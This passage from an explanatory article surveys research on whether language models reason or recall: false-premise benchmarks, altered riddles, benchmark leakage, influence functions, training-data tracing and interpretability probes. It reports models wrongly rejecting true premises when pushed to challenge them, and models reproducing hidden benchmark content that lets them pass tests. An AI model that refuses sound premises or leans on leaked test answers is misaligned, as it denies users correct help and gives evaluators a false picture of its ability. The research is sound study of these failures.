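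They also read 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. At that rate, out of every 100 premises, Gemini 3 Flash would correctly reject about 12 false ones and wrongly reject about 58 true ones. It did better on a set of simple facts with web search turned on, where it accepted 76% of the true premises. Across the four datasets, methods that caught more false premises usually challenged more true ones. For a realistic mix of questions, simply asking the model for an answer worked best.

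*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found a more specific weakness. A model was asked for a total in dollars on a problem that mentioned no prices. When the question began with "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the question supplied an invented price of $3 each, the model multiplied it by 14 and answered $42.

Using the price is defensible, since "given that" usually invites the reader to assume something. When asked about a passage, some models wrote that the passage stated the invented premise, which is harder to defend. These models did respond to the question, because they detected when a number was missing. They checked whether they had enough information to calculate an answer, but not whether the information was true.

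### Familiar problems with a changed detail

A false-premise test works only if the model knows the relevant facts. Altering a well-known puzzle avoids this requirement, because the question contains everything needed for the new answer.

In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the day he leaves to Monday. This version has no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that repeats familiar text will still give an answer about the horse.

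The researchers altered 30 riddles in this way. They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people, who each answered six questions.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern is what we would expect if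 the models were repeating familiar text, and it is difficult to explain if they worked out both versions from scratch.

However, a model can remember the original riddle and still notice the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but usually noticed when one had been altered. A model's tendencies can also differ from test to test. Claude models took the top 11 places on BullshitBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score on the altered riddles.

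The test has two weaknesses. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them detect the change. Also, people rarely ask "How is that possible?" about something ordinary, so a model could reasonably treat the question as a misquoted riddle. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be statistically rational, but argue that the models still failed to check whether this question had one.

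*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar pattern with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models among the 11 tested were close to perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, mostly because they reproduced stock solutions that no longer applied. Prompting for structured thinking improved the results, but the models still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

The problem that Krishna and colleagues found in ELI5 persists. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and their reference answers when neither is in the prompt. On a music task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed four vocal ranges that a hidden test would check but the instructions didn't mention. On 89 coding tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of slightly modified versions. Familiarity accounts for some of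 the score on the originals, but most of the performance carried over to the modified versions.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

Changing the question shows how a model behaves, but not which training documents it drew on. If fine-tuning mostly teaches form, as Zhou and colleagues proposed, the content of an explanation must come from the pretraining data.

Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Extra weight on a document moves the model's parameters in a direction that makes the document more probable. If the same movement also makes the answer more probable, the document has a positive influence on it. In symbols,

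influence = ∇log p(answer | question)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(document)

Each ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, so H⁻¹ accounts for some parameters moving more easily than others. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and simple math problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

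For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were mostly different for each question. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. They tended to show a method, for example in a formula or code, and the same documents influenced many problems of the same type. The models seem to have learned a general procedure from examples and applied it to new numbers.

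An explanation of why bread goes stale probably needs both the fact that starch crystallises and a way to connect a cause to its effect. The model has to get the fact from somewhere, but it could learn how to make the connection from thousands of documents on other subjects. The experiment doesn't test this, because it covered only short factual answers and mathematics. The 5 million documents were also only a small sample of the training data. An influence score estimates the effect of a small change in one document's weight, so it can't show what the model would have written if it had never seen that document.

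OLMoTrace (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for exact matches instead. It works with the institute's Olmo models, whose training data is public and contains trillions of tokens. Within seconds, it finds passages of an answer that appear word for word in that data, keeps the longest and most distinctive ones, and shows the documents that contain them.

A long, distinctive match is good evidence that a model had seen the wording, but not that the document caused the answer. Short matches mean little, because any two explanations of bread will share phrases. An explanation with no match may still be unoriginal, since the search can't detect a stock argument in new words. Most leading chat models have secret training data, so only their developers can run such a search on them.

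Some answers can't have been in the training data. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, so models don't produce every answer by retrieving a stored one. They may still do so for a particular explanation, because a system that can find a new proof can also repeat a standard paragraph on a topic such as starch.

### What happens inside a model before it answers

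Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it works through intermediate steps or recalls an answer as one stored fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" when it has to name the capital of the state that Dallas is in. They found internal features for Texas that became active and then promoted "Austin", alongside a more direct route to the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it was using the intermediate step, not just representing it.

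The team also found planning in rhymed verse. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" before it wrote the second line, which ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a different line that ended in "green". A model trained to predict one token at a time can therefore select a later word in advance and choose earlier words that lead to it.

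This rules out the simplest version of the familiar-text account, in which each word just follows from the ones before it. But a model that plans ahead can still give a stock answer. The verse experiment covers only a single line, whereas an explanation must stay consistent across several paragraphs. The team's method also gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

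Later work has looked for signs that a model detects a false premise internally but answers anyway. Wagner gave five open models (2 to 14 billion parameters) 500 CREPE questions with false premises and 500 without. For each possible warning signal, he measured how often it was stronger for the false-premise question in a random pair with one question of each kind, where guessing would score 0.5.

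| Source of the warning signal | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its own answer | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| The words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| The model's internal state | 0.69 to 0.78 |

The models were about as confident when they answered a flawed question as when they answered a sound one, which fits the idea that they were repeating familiar text. Yet their internal states contained some information about the flaw that didn't appear in their answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found the same in Minerva-7B, a small model that gave 29 wrong answers to 125 prompts built around falsehoods. In 25 of those 29 cases, the true answer could be read from the model's internal states.

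A model cannot necessarily use information that a researcher can read from it, and scores of 0.69 to 0.78 leave many errors. The signal is still useful in practice. Wagner told a model to check every premise, and it challenged sound premises as well as false ones. When he gave that instruction only for questions that the internal signal had flagged, the share of justified challenges tripled.
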